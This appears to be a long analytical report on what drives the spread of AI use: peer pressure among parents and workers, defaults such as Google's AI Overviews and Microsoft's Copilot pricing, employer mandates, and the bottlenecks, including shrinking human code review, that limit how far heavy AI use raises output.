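Each parent made four bids, one each for 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state using AI. Only the bid for the percentage closest to the real figure counted. A straight line through the bids rises by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers, from about $17 at 20 percent to about $28 at 80 percent, an increase of more than 60 percent.

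These dollar amounts alone don't give a response slope, which also depends on how many parents are close to buying. As a rough illustration, if parents' bids were spread evenly between nothing and $60, a rise of $1.83 would take about 3 percent of parents past any given price. That would mean 3 points of extra adoption for every 10 points of use by others, or a response slope of 0.3 and a social multiplier of about 1.4. This estimate would apply to the paid plan, since 94.5 percent of the parents said their teenager already used AI at least rarely.

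One weakness is that every parent saw all four situations together. Someone filling in four boxes labelled with rising percentages may feel that the answers should rise too. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that parents' views on banning AI did not change with other teenagers' use, though they might have if parents had been guessing what the researchers wanted. That is reasonable, but they asked each parent about a ban only once, so parents had less of a hint about what answer was expected. None of their experiments compared bids between parents who had received different figures.

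### Warnings that changed beliefs but not bids

Before the bidding, all parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. Half of them, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20 percent worse on quantitative reasoning once they lost access.

The warning changed parents' beliefs but had next to no effect on their bids. Parents who had read it expected AI use to damage students' skills on average, while the others still expected a benefit. Warned parents bid only 36 cents less, well within the margin of error. The data rule out a fall of much more than $2.50 on an average bid of about $23. Warned parents also responded to other teenagers' use as strongly as the other parents did.

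The warning did not make parents less willing to pay for AI for their own child, but 57 percent of the warned parents said they would prefer that no student used it, compared with 44 percent of the others.

The result depended partly on what else parents had read. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 999 parents and left out the sentence about AI's benefits, the warning cut bids by $4.22, or nearly a fifth, and weakened parents' response to other teenagers' use by about a third. So warnings can reduce demand, although parents are unlikely to hear about AI's harms without also hearing about its benefits.

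### Pressure or learning

Parents might bid more when other teenagers use AI because they take that use as a sign that AI is good. In that case, a rise in adoption would be nothing to regret. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this explanation in two further experiments. If it is correct, hearing that most teenagers use AI should improve parents' opinion of AI and make them less inclined to ban it.

In one experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was about the same in both groups, but with so few parents the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. In the other, 674 parents saw survey figures showing that either 40 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who saw the higher figure did not rate an AI product significantly better, were about as likely to support a ban, and did not consider AI skills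 more important for their child's future.

This is decent evidence against learning, but it is weaker than it looks because the figures moved parents' beliefs about other teenagers by only 15 points. At the rate in the main experiment, that would raise the average bid by less than $3, and a change of opinion that produced such a small increase might not show up on a ten-point rating of quality.

Parents' own explanations also point to pressure. In the small experiment, where every parent had read the warning, most agreed that a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, and most said they would be unlikely to allow it if no classmates used it. In the main experiment, 458 parents wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it. Asked why, only 20 percent cited fear of the child falling behind, though this was the most common reason. Others allowed AI only for hobbies or under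 supervision, or said they had no control over it. A parent who lets a child write stories with a chatbot but wants it kept out of homework isn't giving in to pressure, so the number of parents acting against their own wishes because of other families was far below 458.

### The collective trap

In a collective trap, each person adopts because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did. Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists had already used real money to measure one on social media, among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the average amounts for students who used each platform.

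| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for quitting while everyone else stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for quitting when the researchers offered fellow students money to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for all participating students to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The $55 in the top row overstates what TikTok was worth to the average user, because much of it came from not wanting to be the only one left out. The same users would have paid to remove TikTok from their campus. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. By contrast, only 5 percent of students wanted to do without map apps.

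About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but when asked directly, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an earlier version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that students put the chance of the campus-wide Instagram shutdown at about 45 percent. Some may therefore have thought less carefully about their valuations than if they had been sure the shutdown would happen.

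The parents' dilemma is similar. In a made-up example, AI costs $20 and a parent thinks it does $30 of long-term harm to a child's skills. If the child is the only one in the class to use it, the child gains an advantage that the parent values at $40. If all the classmates use it and the child does not, the child falls behind, which the parent counts as a $60 loss. If everyone in the class uses it, nobody gets ahead.

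| | No classmate uses AI | Every classmate uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| This child does not use it | $0 | −$60 |
| This child uses it | −$10 | −$50 |

The parent refuses AI when no classmate uses it but buys it when they all do, and then ends up $50 worse off than if nobody had started. If gains and losses change in proportion to the share of classmates who use AI, this parent's threshold for buying it is 50 percent.

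If a convincing warning raises the parent's estimate of harm from $30 to $35, the threshold rises to 75 percent. That could make a difference in a class where few children use AI. In a class where nine in ten already do, the parent still buys, but would gain more than before from an agreement that nobody buys. Information alone may therefore slow adoption early on but do little later, when each family can change only its own child's use. Other families' use would fall only if they acted together or the school set a rule.

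The example doesn't explain everything in the experiment. A parent who followed it would bid $5 less after the warning whatever the classmates did, but in the main experiment warned parents did not bid less even when only 20 percent of other teenagers used AI. One explanation consistent with Bursztyn and colleagues' formal model is that a child's skills are worth less if everyone else's skills also decline, so the child has less to lose by using AI. Reading one paragraph about a study may also change parents' guesses about test scores more easily than it changes their purchases.

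According to the 2026 paper on social media, early adopters in a trap are mostly people who benefit from the platform, since they join when there is hardly any fear of missing out. Later users are more often people who would rather it did not exist. If AI in schools spreads like this, the first families to use it get what they want but make refusing harder for everyone else. A supplier can profit from the same effect. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people without its product, citing the green bubbles that mark messages from people who don't own an iPhone.

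AI also resembles a map app more than Instagram does, because it is useful even when nobody else has it. At Middlebury College in Vermont, the share of students who used AI for their studies rose from 9 percent before spring 2023 to 83 percent in autumn 2024, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). More than two-thirds of students believed that it improved their understanding of course material. Nobody has run the most important test from the social media study on AI, which would be to ask parents or students how much they would pay for everybody to give it up. The parents who answered questions about a ban had no money at stake.

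### What students and workers say about keeping up

Students often mention their classmates when they explain why they use AI. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), about 30 percent of surveyed students chose peer norms as one of the circumstances behind AI use that might break the rules. One student interviewed for *It's OK Because* (2026) felt that classmates who used ChatGPT were ahead "because they just saved four hours". At work, 65 percent of AI users fear falling behind if they don't keep up with it, according to CXM's *Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index* (2026), a trade report on a Microsoft survey of 20,000 people.

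These remarks are weak evidence of what caused anyone to start using AI. Both interview studies that collected them treat them as justifications, and "everybody does it" is a convenient excuse for something a person wanted to do anyway. One participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) guessed that 90 percent of students used AI, but people who want to excuse their own use have a reason to guess high. Microsoft's survey covered only people who already use AI, so it doesn't show whether the same worry would persuade non-users to start.

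### Hiding AI use, or avoiding it

Other people's opinions can also slow AI adoption. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories. After each choice, workers saw the answer of an AI model that was right 85 percent of the time, and could switch to it if it differed from their own. The job paid $10, and 30 percent of the workers would get another session at $20, with the selection based partly on a personnel specialist's ratings.

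For some workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this. The second group switched in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 79.1 percent.

Almog's explanation is that a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85 percent sure of their own. A worker who expects the specialist to mark them down for relying on AI will switch only below some lower figure, perhaps 75 percent. When they are between 75 and 85 percent sure, they keep an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's. The effect may well be stronger in ordinary jobs with vaguer standards, since Almog's workers knew that the specialist had been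 told to judge expected accuracy alone.

Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record on Upwork made no difference. Their fears had some basis. Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the partner they ended up with. They marked a person down slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three times than for giving one wrong answer.

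Chatbot users face similar judgements. In four experiments with 4,439 people, described in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse evaluations. Observers thought them lazier and less competent than people who had help from a colleague or from other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*. This can hurt their chances of getting hired. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) describes a seminar where students avoided AI, even though it was allowed, because they did not want others to think they were cheating.

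Hidden use weakens the influence of eager adopters, because people can't follow an example they don't see. Suppose that in one workplace each extra percentage point of visible AI use leads another 0.6 percent of people to adopt. If everyone is open about their use, the social multiplier is 2.5. If half of the users hide it, each extra point of actual use leads only 0.3 percent to adopt, and the multiplier falls to about 1.4. In an earlier poster, Reif (2024) suggested that the penalty may also stop people from sharing what they have learned about using AI well, which would hurt even colleagues who already use it.

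Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend that companies make engineers' use of coding agents visible to one another. Almog's experiment suggests that it matters who sees that use. An engineer may be glad to show a tool to a teammate who also uses it, but reluctant to have a manager count how often they rely on it.

The penalty seems to shrink as AI use becomes normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) tested whether developers judged code more harshly when a note said that AI had helped write it. Nearly 98 percent of the developers used AI to generate code themselves, and the study detected no penalty. Gai and colleagues had earlier found a penalty in a group of engineers of whom only 41 percent had adopted AI, but not among the adopters themselves. These comparisons are between different people, and adopters may have thought well of AI before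 they started using it. If the penalty does fade as more people adopt AI, eager users would have the least influence where few others use it, because they have the most reason to keep quiet there.

Where colleagues are already enthusiastic about AI, people may hide their doubts. A lecturer who took part in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed attempt to use AI, because they were "in love with AI" and would not listen to criticism. If others do the same, their colleagues will hear mostly about successes and expect more from AI than it delivers.

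## AI that suppliers and employers choose for the user

A lot of AI use begins without any choice by the user, when a supplier adds AI to a product people already have or an employer tells staff to use it. Engineers who try a coding agent because their teammates have one still make a choice, and so do parents who pay for a chatbot because other parents do. If enough use begins without that choice, adoption could rise quickly even though few users were eager.

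### How a default works

A supplier can spread AI by turning on a feature by default in an existing product. To remove it, the user has to spend effort or money, or give up the rest of the product. The supplier counts everyone who stays, so the total looks the same as if they had all asked for the feature.

Let v be what the feature is worth to a person after any extra charge, which is negative for someone who would rather not have it. Let c be the trouble of changing the setting. Then

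- if the feature starts switched off, the person uses it only if v > c
- if it starts switched on, the person keeps it unless v < −c

A user whose v lies between −c and c keeps whatever the supplier chose. Suppose 10 percent of customers like a feature enough to switch it on, and 15 percent dislike it enough to switch it off. Adoption will be 10 percent if the feature is off by default and 85 percent if it is on by default. The eager group is the same 10 percent in both cases, and readers can't infer its size from an adoption figure of 85 percent.

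How hard it is to leave also depends on what people know. Someone who does not know about the setting cannot use it. If they think they can only avoid the feature by canceling the product, they will keep both as long as the product as a whole is worth the price.

### Google's AI answers in search

AI Overviews are short answers written by Google's AI that usually appear above the ordinary search results. Google decides which searches get one. It introduced them to American users in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries later that year, according to PhoneArena's *Google finally lets websites opt out of AI Search*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found them on about 18 percent of the searches that a panel of users made in spring 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on about 42 percent of searches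 in January and February 2026. The true increase is uncertain because the two groups of users differed, and people may have started asking questions that are more likely to produce an AI answer.

Google reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries shown in its search results, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. Its Gemini app, a chatbot that people have to open, has just over 900 million. Anyone who searches for a train time and gets a summary presumably counts as an AI Overviews user, whether or not they read it.

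Users cannot switch off Google's AI summaries. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature of search and suggests a filter that shows only web links, which the user has to choose after each search. Google offers two other controls, but neither removes the summaries from a user's results. Website owners can keep their pages out of the summaries, and since the end of November 2026, users can keep their search history while stopping Google from training AI on it (Google, *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

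Google has told American schools that it cannot take AI out of its search products. Yet *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that Los Angeles's school district, which has half a million students, disabled AI Overviews on its devices in mid-November, probably with another company's software. Agarwal and Sen also removed the summaries with a browser extension. Hiding them is evidently possible, so the lack of an off switch looks like a commercial decision. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Google's answer that it was giving schools "more choice, not less". Google said its AI features for schools would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers.

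### Copilot and the price of Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and other office software. Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025. In Australia, the yearly price rose at the next renewal from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

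Existing subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan, which kept their old features and price and left out Copilot. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, neither Microsoft's two emails to subscribers nor its blog post mentioned the Classic plans. Subscribers saw the Classic offer only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page.

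Suppose a subscriber values the office software at A$300 a year and Copilot at nothing. If she thinks her only choices are to pay A$159 or cancel, she pays, and Microsoft gains a paying AI customer who may never open Copilot. If she knows about the Classic plan, she will switch and save A$50, unless the saving isn't worth the trouble to her. If all 2.7 million customers stayed on the new plans, they would pay A$108 million to A$135 million more each year.

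Microsoft has admitted that the emails and the blog post did not mention the Classic plans, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a commentary on the case by the law firm Maddocks. Microsoft argues that the Classic plan was a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, with no further AI updates and a limited life. It also points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025 that mentioned the plan. It argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that Copilot was one such change.

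That last argument matters beyond Australia because, if it is right, a person who subscribed to a word processor years ago has already agreed to whatever AI the supplier adds later. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty persuading the court, because the company's emails described the choices without mentioning a cheaper one. The court had not ruled when the firm wrote on 20 July 2026.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation a week later. A yearly Personal plan there costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The CMA has made no finding so far. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), it promises an update by the end of the year.

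### How many people switch the AI off

Companies know how many customers leave a default but seldom publish the number. The ACCC believes that many subscribers would have chosen the Classic plan had they known about it, but its statement does not give the number who found it and switched. That number would be a poor guide to what people wanted, because most subscribers could see the offer only after they started to cancel.

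Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives better evidence on search. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension assigned each person at random to one of three versions of Google. The first group saw ordinary search, including AI Overviews. For the second group, the extension deleted these summaries and moved the other results up. For the third group, the extension sent searches to AI Mode, a version of Google that works like a chatbot.

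More than 95 percent of people in each of the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure. Those without summaries searched as often as the others and were about equally satisfied with the results. But on searches that would have produced a summary, they clicked on more links to other websites, with an average of 0.61 clicks compared with 0.38 among people who saw the summary.

Many people in the AI Mode group opted out. They were much more likely than other participants to uninstall the extension, even though they lost a bonus payment by doing so, or to install another one that bypassed AI Mode and restored plain web results. The change was large and hard to ignore. Part of the reaction may have been annoyance at a new layout, which could fade in time.

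People therefore seem to put up with AI that they can scroll past and to leave when it replaces what they were using. If few people turn off a feature they can scroll past, that is weak evidence that they want it. The people who saw summaries clicked on fewer links, so many of them must have used the answers, and the summaries may have saved them time that a satisfaction survey would not detect. But this use still shows far less attachment than paying for a chatbot and using it every day.

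A default can also affect people who never wanted the feature. If 42 percent of searches produce a summary and each summary reduces clicks to other websites by 0.23, Google sends those sites about a tenth of a click less per search, a drop of roughly a sixth. Agarwal and Sen later slightly raised their estimate of the fall in clicks on searches with a summary, to 39.8 percent. Websites that earn money from visitors may publish less as a result, which would make the web worse even for people who scroll past every AI answer.

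### Employers who require AI

Employees may have even less choice than customers. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that he expected all of them to use AI routinely. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

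Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was stricter. He said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up for the company's AI coding tools. He then held a Saturday meeting with those who had not, and fired a few who had no good reason. Later that year, Meta told employees that their 2026 reviews would assess what they had achieved with AI, according to Business Insider.

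Armstrong required people to sign up but did not yet expect them to use the tools every day, so his order raised the adoption rate but may have done little for intensity of use. Meta's policy rewards results, so it is harder to satisfy by logging in and asking a chatbot something trivial. All three employers are technology companies whose executives had reasons to publicize their enthusiasm for AI, so they may not be typical.

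*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reviews studies of who uses AI at work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI can help with, and found that encouragement from employers substantially raised both the share of workers who used AI and how much they used it. This encouragement included providing a company chatbot and promoting its use. Employers' restrictions were one of the main barriers for workers who did not use AI. Bick and colleagues compared the United States with Europe and found that differences in demographics, kinds of firms and employers' encouragement explained most of the gap in AI use at work.

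If an employer blocks chatbots, a worker who would happily use one appears in the statistics as a non-user, just as someone who never opens Copilot may appear as a customer. In the Danish survey, men were more likely to say that restrictions kept them from using AI, while women more often said that they needed training, so lifting a ban would probably help some workers more than others.

The link between encouragement and use is partly due to selection, because employers have more reason to promote AI where it suits the work, and employees who already use it are more likely to notice a company policy on it. Still, the firm seems to matter, since use of Microsoft 365 Copilot differed widely between firms in Dillon and colleagues' randomized trial.

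Henseke's own results suggest that workers do some of the choosing. He analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12 percent of whom used generative AI at work. People used it more in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, and this relationship was stronger among workers with a university-level education and among those with a say in workplace decisions. It did not vary with workplace size. Henseke concludes that workers' skills and the content of their jobs shape adoption alongside company policy. But most of the interviews were in the first half of 2024, before the orders at Shopify, Coinbase and Meta, so employers may well have more influence now.

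### Whether the people who decide are the eager minority

Suppliers and executives could be seen as the eager minority in another form. Lütke fits that description, since his memo said that he used AI all the time. A chief executive like him can turn personal enthusiasm for AI into thousands of users in a few weeks, even if those people would not yet have chosen to use it themselves.

Many executives are not eager adopters. In OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, executives used it less than the average user at their firm. The European executives in an experiment by Baumann and colleagues planned to spend more on AI after hearing how much their rivals had invested. A manager who orders staff to use AI for that reason is following other firms.

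Suppliers are eager to sell AI, but that doesn't make them eager users. Google would probably put AI answers into search even if the heaviest users of coding agents disappeared, because it can pay for them with its advertising revenue. By the vanishing-minority test, those users have little influence on whether 2.5 billion people see AI Overviews each month. Microsoft's price rise makes people who never asked for Copilot help pay for it, which reverses the usual story that enthusiasts pay for AI that everyone else later gets cheaply.

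If suppliers and executives count as part of the eager minority, then a minority can be said to set the pace, but the claim is almost empty because a small group makes the first decision about nearly every product, including products that nobody likes. How others could affect the pace depends on why people use AI. If people adopt it because they admire the enthusiasts or fear them as competitors, no single decision will stop it, but if they have it by default, one company, employer or court can change the number of users within days, as Los Angeles's school district did over a weekend.

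The two explanations can also work together. In Granovetter's threshold model, people respond to how many others have adopted, not why. If a few large employers required their staff to use AI, that could take an industry past its critical mass, and firms that were waiting for their rivals would then follow voluntarily. This works only if those firms see compulsory use as a sign that AI is worth having. An accountant who knows that a competitor's staff log in once a week to satisfy their manager has little reason to copy them.

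### Whether light use becomes heavy use

Defaults can give billions of people some contact with AI, but much of that contact is slight and may stay that way. Reading a two-sentence summary does not teach someone to give an agent a day's work. Even when people choose to open an AI tool, they use it for a limited part of their work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode and Google's service for developers in April 2026. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for only 21 percent of tasks. People used it for more than three-quarters of tasks in only 3 percent of occupations.

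These figures leave out AI Overviews, as well as businesses' use of Google's models through paid access, where some of the most intensive use would appear. So they probably understate how deeply AI has entered the firms that spend the most on it. For everyone else, they suggest that even people who deliberately open a chatbot tend to use it for a small part of the job.

In the randomized trial, Copilot reduced the time people spent on email but did not change how many tasks they did or which ones. It might have seemed the tool most likely to turn light use into heavier use, because it comes inside software that office workers already have open all day. Henseke also found no detectable effect of AI adoption on the tasks that European workers reported, although in 2024 most of them had not been using it for long.

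One reason to think light use could still deepen is that suppliers can build on it. In early 2026 Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode, so a person who reads a summary can now ask a follow-up question and end up in a conversation with a chatbot. AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, and some of them must have arrived this way without deciding to try a chatbot. The participants who left AI Mode had no choice about when to use it, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people who reach it one question at a time will respond.

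The other reason involves employers. About 8 percent of the Danish workers who used chatbots said that AI had given them entirely new tasks, but the share was 17 percent where employers actively promoted AI. Those employers may have promoted AI in jobs where it was most useful. But they also trained people and gave them permission to work differently, which a software update cannot do.

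## Why heavy use by a few changes most work slowly

Someone who uses AI all day still has to wait for the slowest steps in a job. A programmer whose agent writes a new feature in an hour may wait a week for a colleague to check it, and longer for a manager to decide whether customers want it. So the effect of heavy use on an industry's output depends on how much of the work AI speeds up and by how much.

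### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a team needs ten weeks to produce a new version of its software, four to write the code and six to plan, review and test it. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the new version takes eight weeks, and the team can produce 25 percent more in a year. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team would still need six weeks, so its output could rise by two-thirds at most. In general,

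overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work accelerated (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
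|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

A team that makes 40 percent of its work ten times faster saves less time than one that makes 80 percent twice as fast. Firms that already spend thousands of dollars per employee on coding agents may therefore gain little from spending more to speed up coding.

### From code to released software

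Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in coding remains after the later steps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers save their work in batches called commits and combine these into pull requests, which propose a change for others to review. Occasionally they publish a release that people can install.

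The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over 30 weeks. The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30.

| What they counted | Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types | Agents that work while the developer watches |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
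| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unsupervised added another 34 percent to commits. For a developer who used all three kinds of tool, commits rose by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent. Putting a coding speed-up of s = 2.8 and an overall speed-up of 1.3 into the bottleneck formula gives p ≈ 0.36. Taken at face value, this result means that coding is about 36 percent of what limits releases, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent.

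That 36 percent is only an illustration. The rise in commits includes work by unsupervised agents, but the rise in releases does not, because those agents cannot publish releases. Without the agents' work, commits rose by about 140 percent, and coding's share is 40 percent. If coding is measured by lines of code instead, which rose nearly elevenfold without the agents' work, the share is 25 percent.

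The formula also divides work into a part that AI speeds up and a part that it leaves alone, but AI agents helped with some of the later steps as well. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool. Releases rose 29 percent among users of Claude Code, but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each step combines the output of the step before it with people's effort:

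gain at the next step = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the gain at the earlier step, and θ is how heavily the next step depends on it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra output from one step can make up for a shortage of effort at the next. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes the bottleneck formula, with θ in place of p and A in place of s.

The researchers estimate from the autocomplete figures that θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25. Doubling one step's output would then raise the next step's by 43 percent, compared with 60 percent if σ were 0.5. Under these estimates, no gain at one step could raise the next step's output by more than 59 percent. This suggests that people's effort is even harder to replace than the bottleneck formula implies, although the researchers call their model highly stylized and fitted it to only five figures.

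Software also has to find users. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before, but these figures aren't enough to tell which.

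### Who checks the extra code

One company's experience shows what can happen when the step after coding reaches capacity. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (changes accepted into the firm's code). The firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests.

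The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after it. The order changed little. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. Compared with colleagues in the same month, developers who used AI eventually produced about 1.5 times as much as before. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among users and non-users alike, and the study cannot show how much of it AI caused.

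The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5 and 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Part of this gap probably exists because productive developers use AI more. Heavy use was also expensive, since spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months.

By April 2026 the firm's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mainly by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers checked 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent.

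Heavy AI users can make more work for everyone else, so even colleagues who never use AI may get less done. Scientific American describes engineers who have to help colleagues finish incomplete AI-written software, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. But these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, so the missing reviews may still cause problems for the firm later.

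The least-checked code seems to come from the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Other people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably accounted for much of it. "Fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, already got less review than others in early 2024, at about 50 percent, and their rate later fell below 30 percent.

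### What firms need before AI pays

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They consider AI transformative but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than AI's capabilities will. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. On their account, heavy use by a few firms cannot by itself speed up a hospital, because the hospital's own staff have to change how they work.

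*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt prediction tools slowly, but it is less relevant to uses such as drafting letters, where a person can spot most mistakes.

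Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the spending on skills, data and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Electricity is the standard example. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. The big gains came later, when they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Studies that He and colleagues cite found that spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when combined with new skills, reorganised work and more decision-making by lower-level staff.

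*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) provides evidence that earlier investments affect which firms adopt AI. It compares American firms that faced more or less pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic, depending on how much rival employers in their local labour markets were offering it. When the share of a firm's job advertisements offering remote work rose by 10 percentage points in 2021 and 2022, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about four in every 1,000 advertisements.

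Schubert thinks remote work led firms to build cloud and data systems and hire technical staff and managers, which then made AI easier to adopt. The effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. He takes this as a sign that remote work had suited them badly and they were using AI to make up for it. The study uses job advertisements, which show what firms officially want from new staff but don't capture employees who start using a chatbot without telling anyone. Still, it gives some reason to think early adopters had a head start, in systems and staff, that later adopters don't get by subscribing to an AI tool.

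Executives have similar complaints. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a dinner for heads of human resources. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved, and others thought they might have to redesign whole workflows. Anthropic's filing to sell shares lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Some of Peck's other sources are consultants who sell help with reorganisation, so they benefit if firms believe they need it.

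### Why the slow steps may speed up

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. One reason to doubt this claim is that agents can take over the slow steps too. If AI sped up 80 percent of the work instead of 36 percent, by the same factor of 2.8, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.3-fold to about 2.1-fold.

This has begun in software. The unsupervised agents that Demirer and colleagues studied raised pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent, because they submit pull requests themselves. AI reviewers have also replaced some human review at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Steps such as deciding what to build are harder for agents to take over, because no test can quickly show whether the decision was right.

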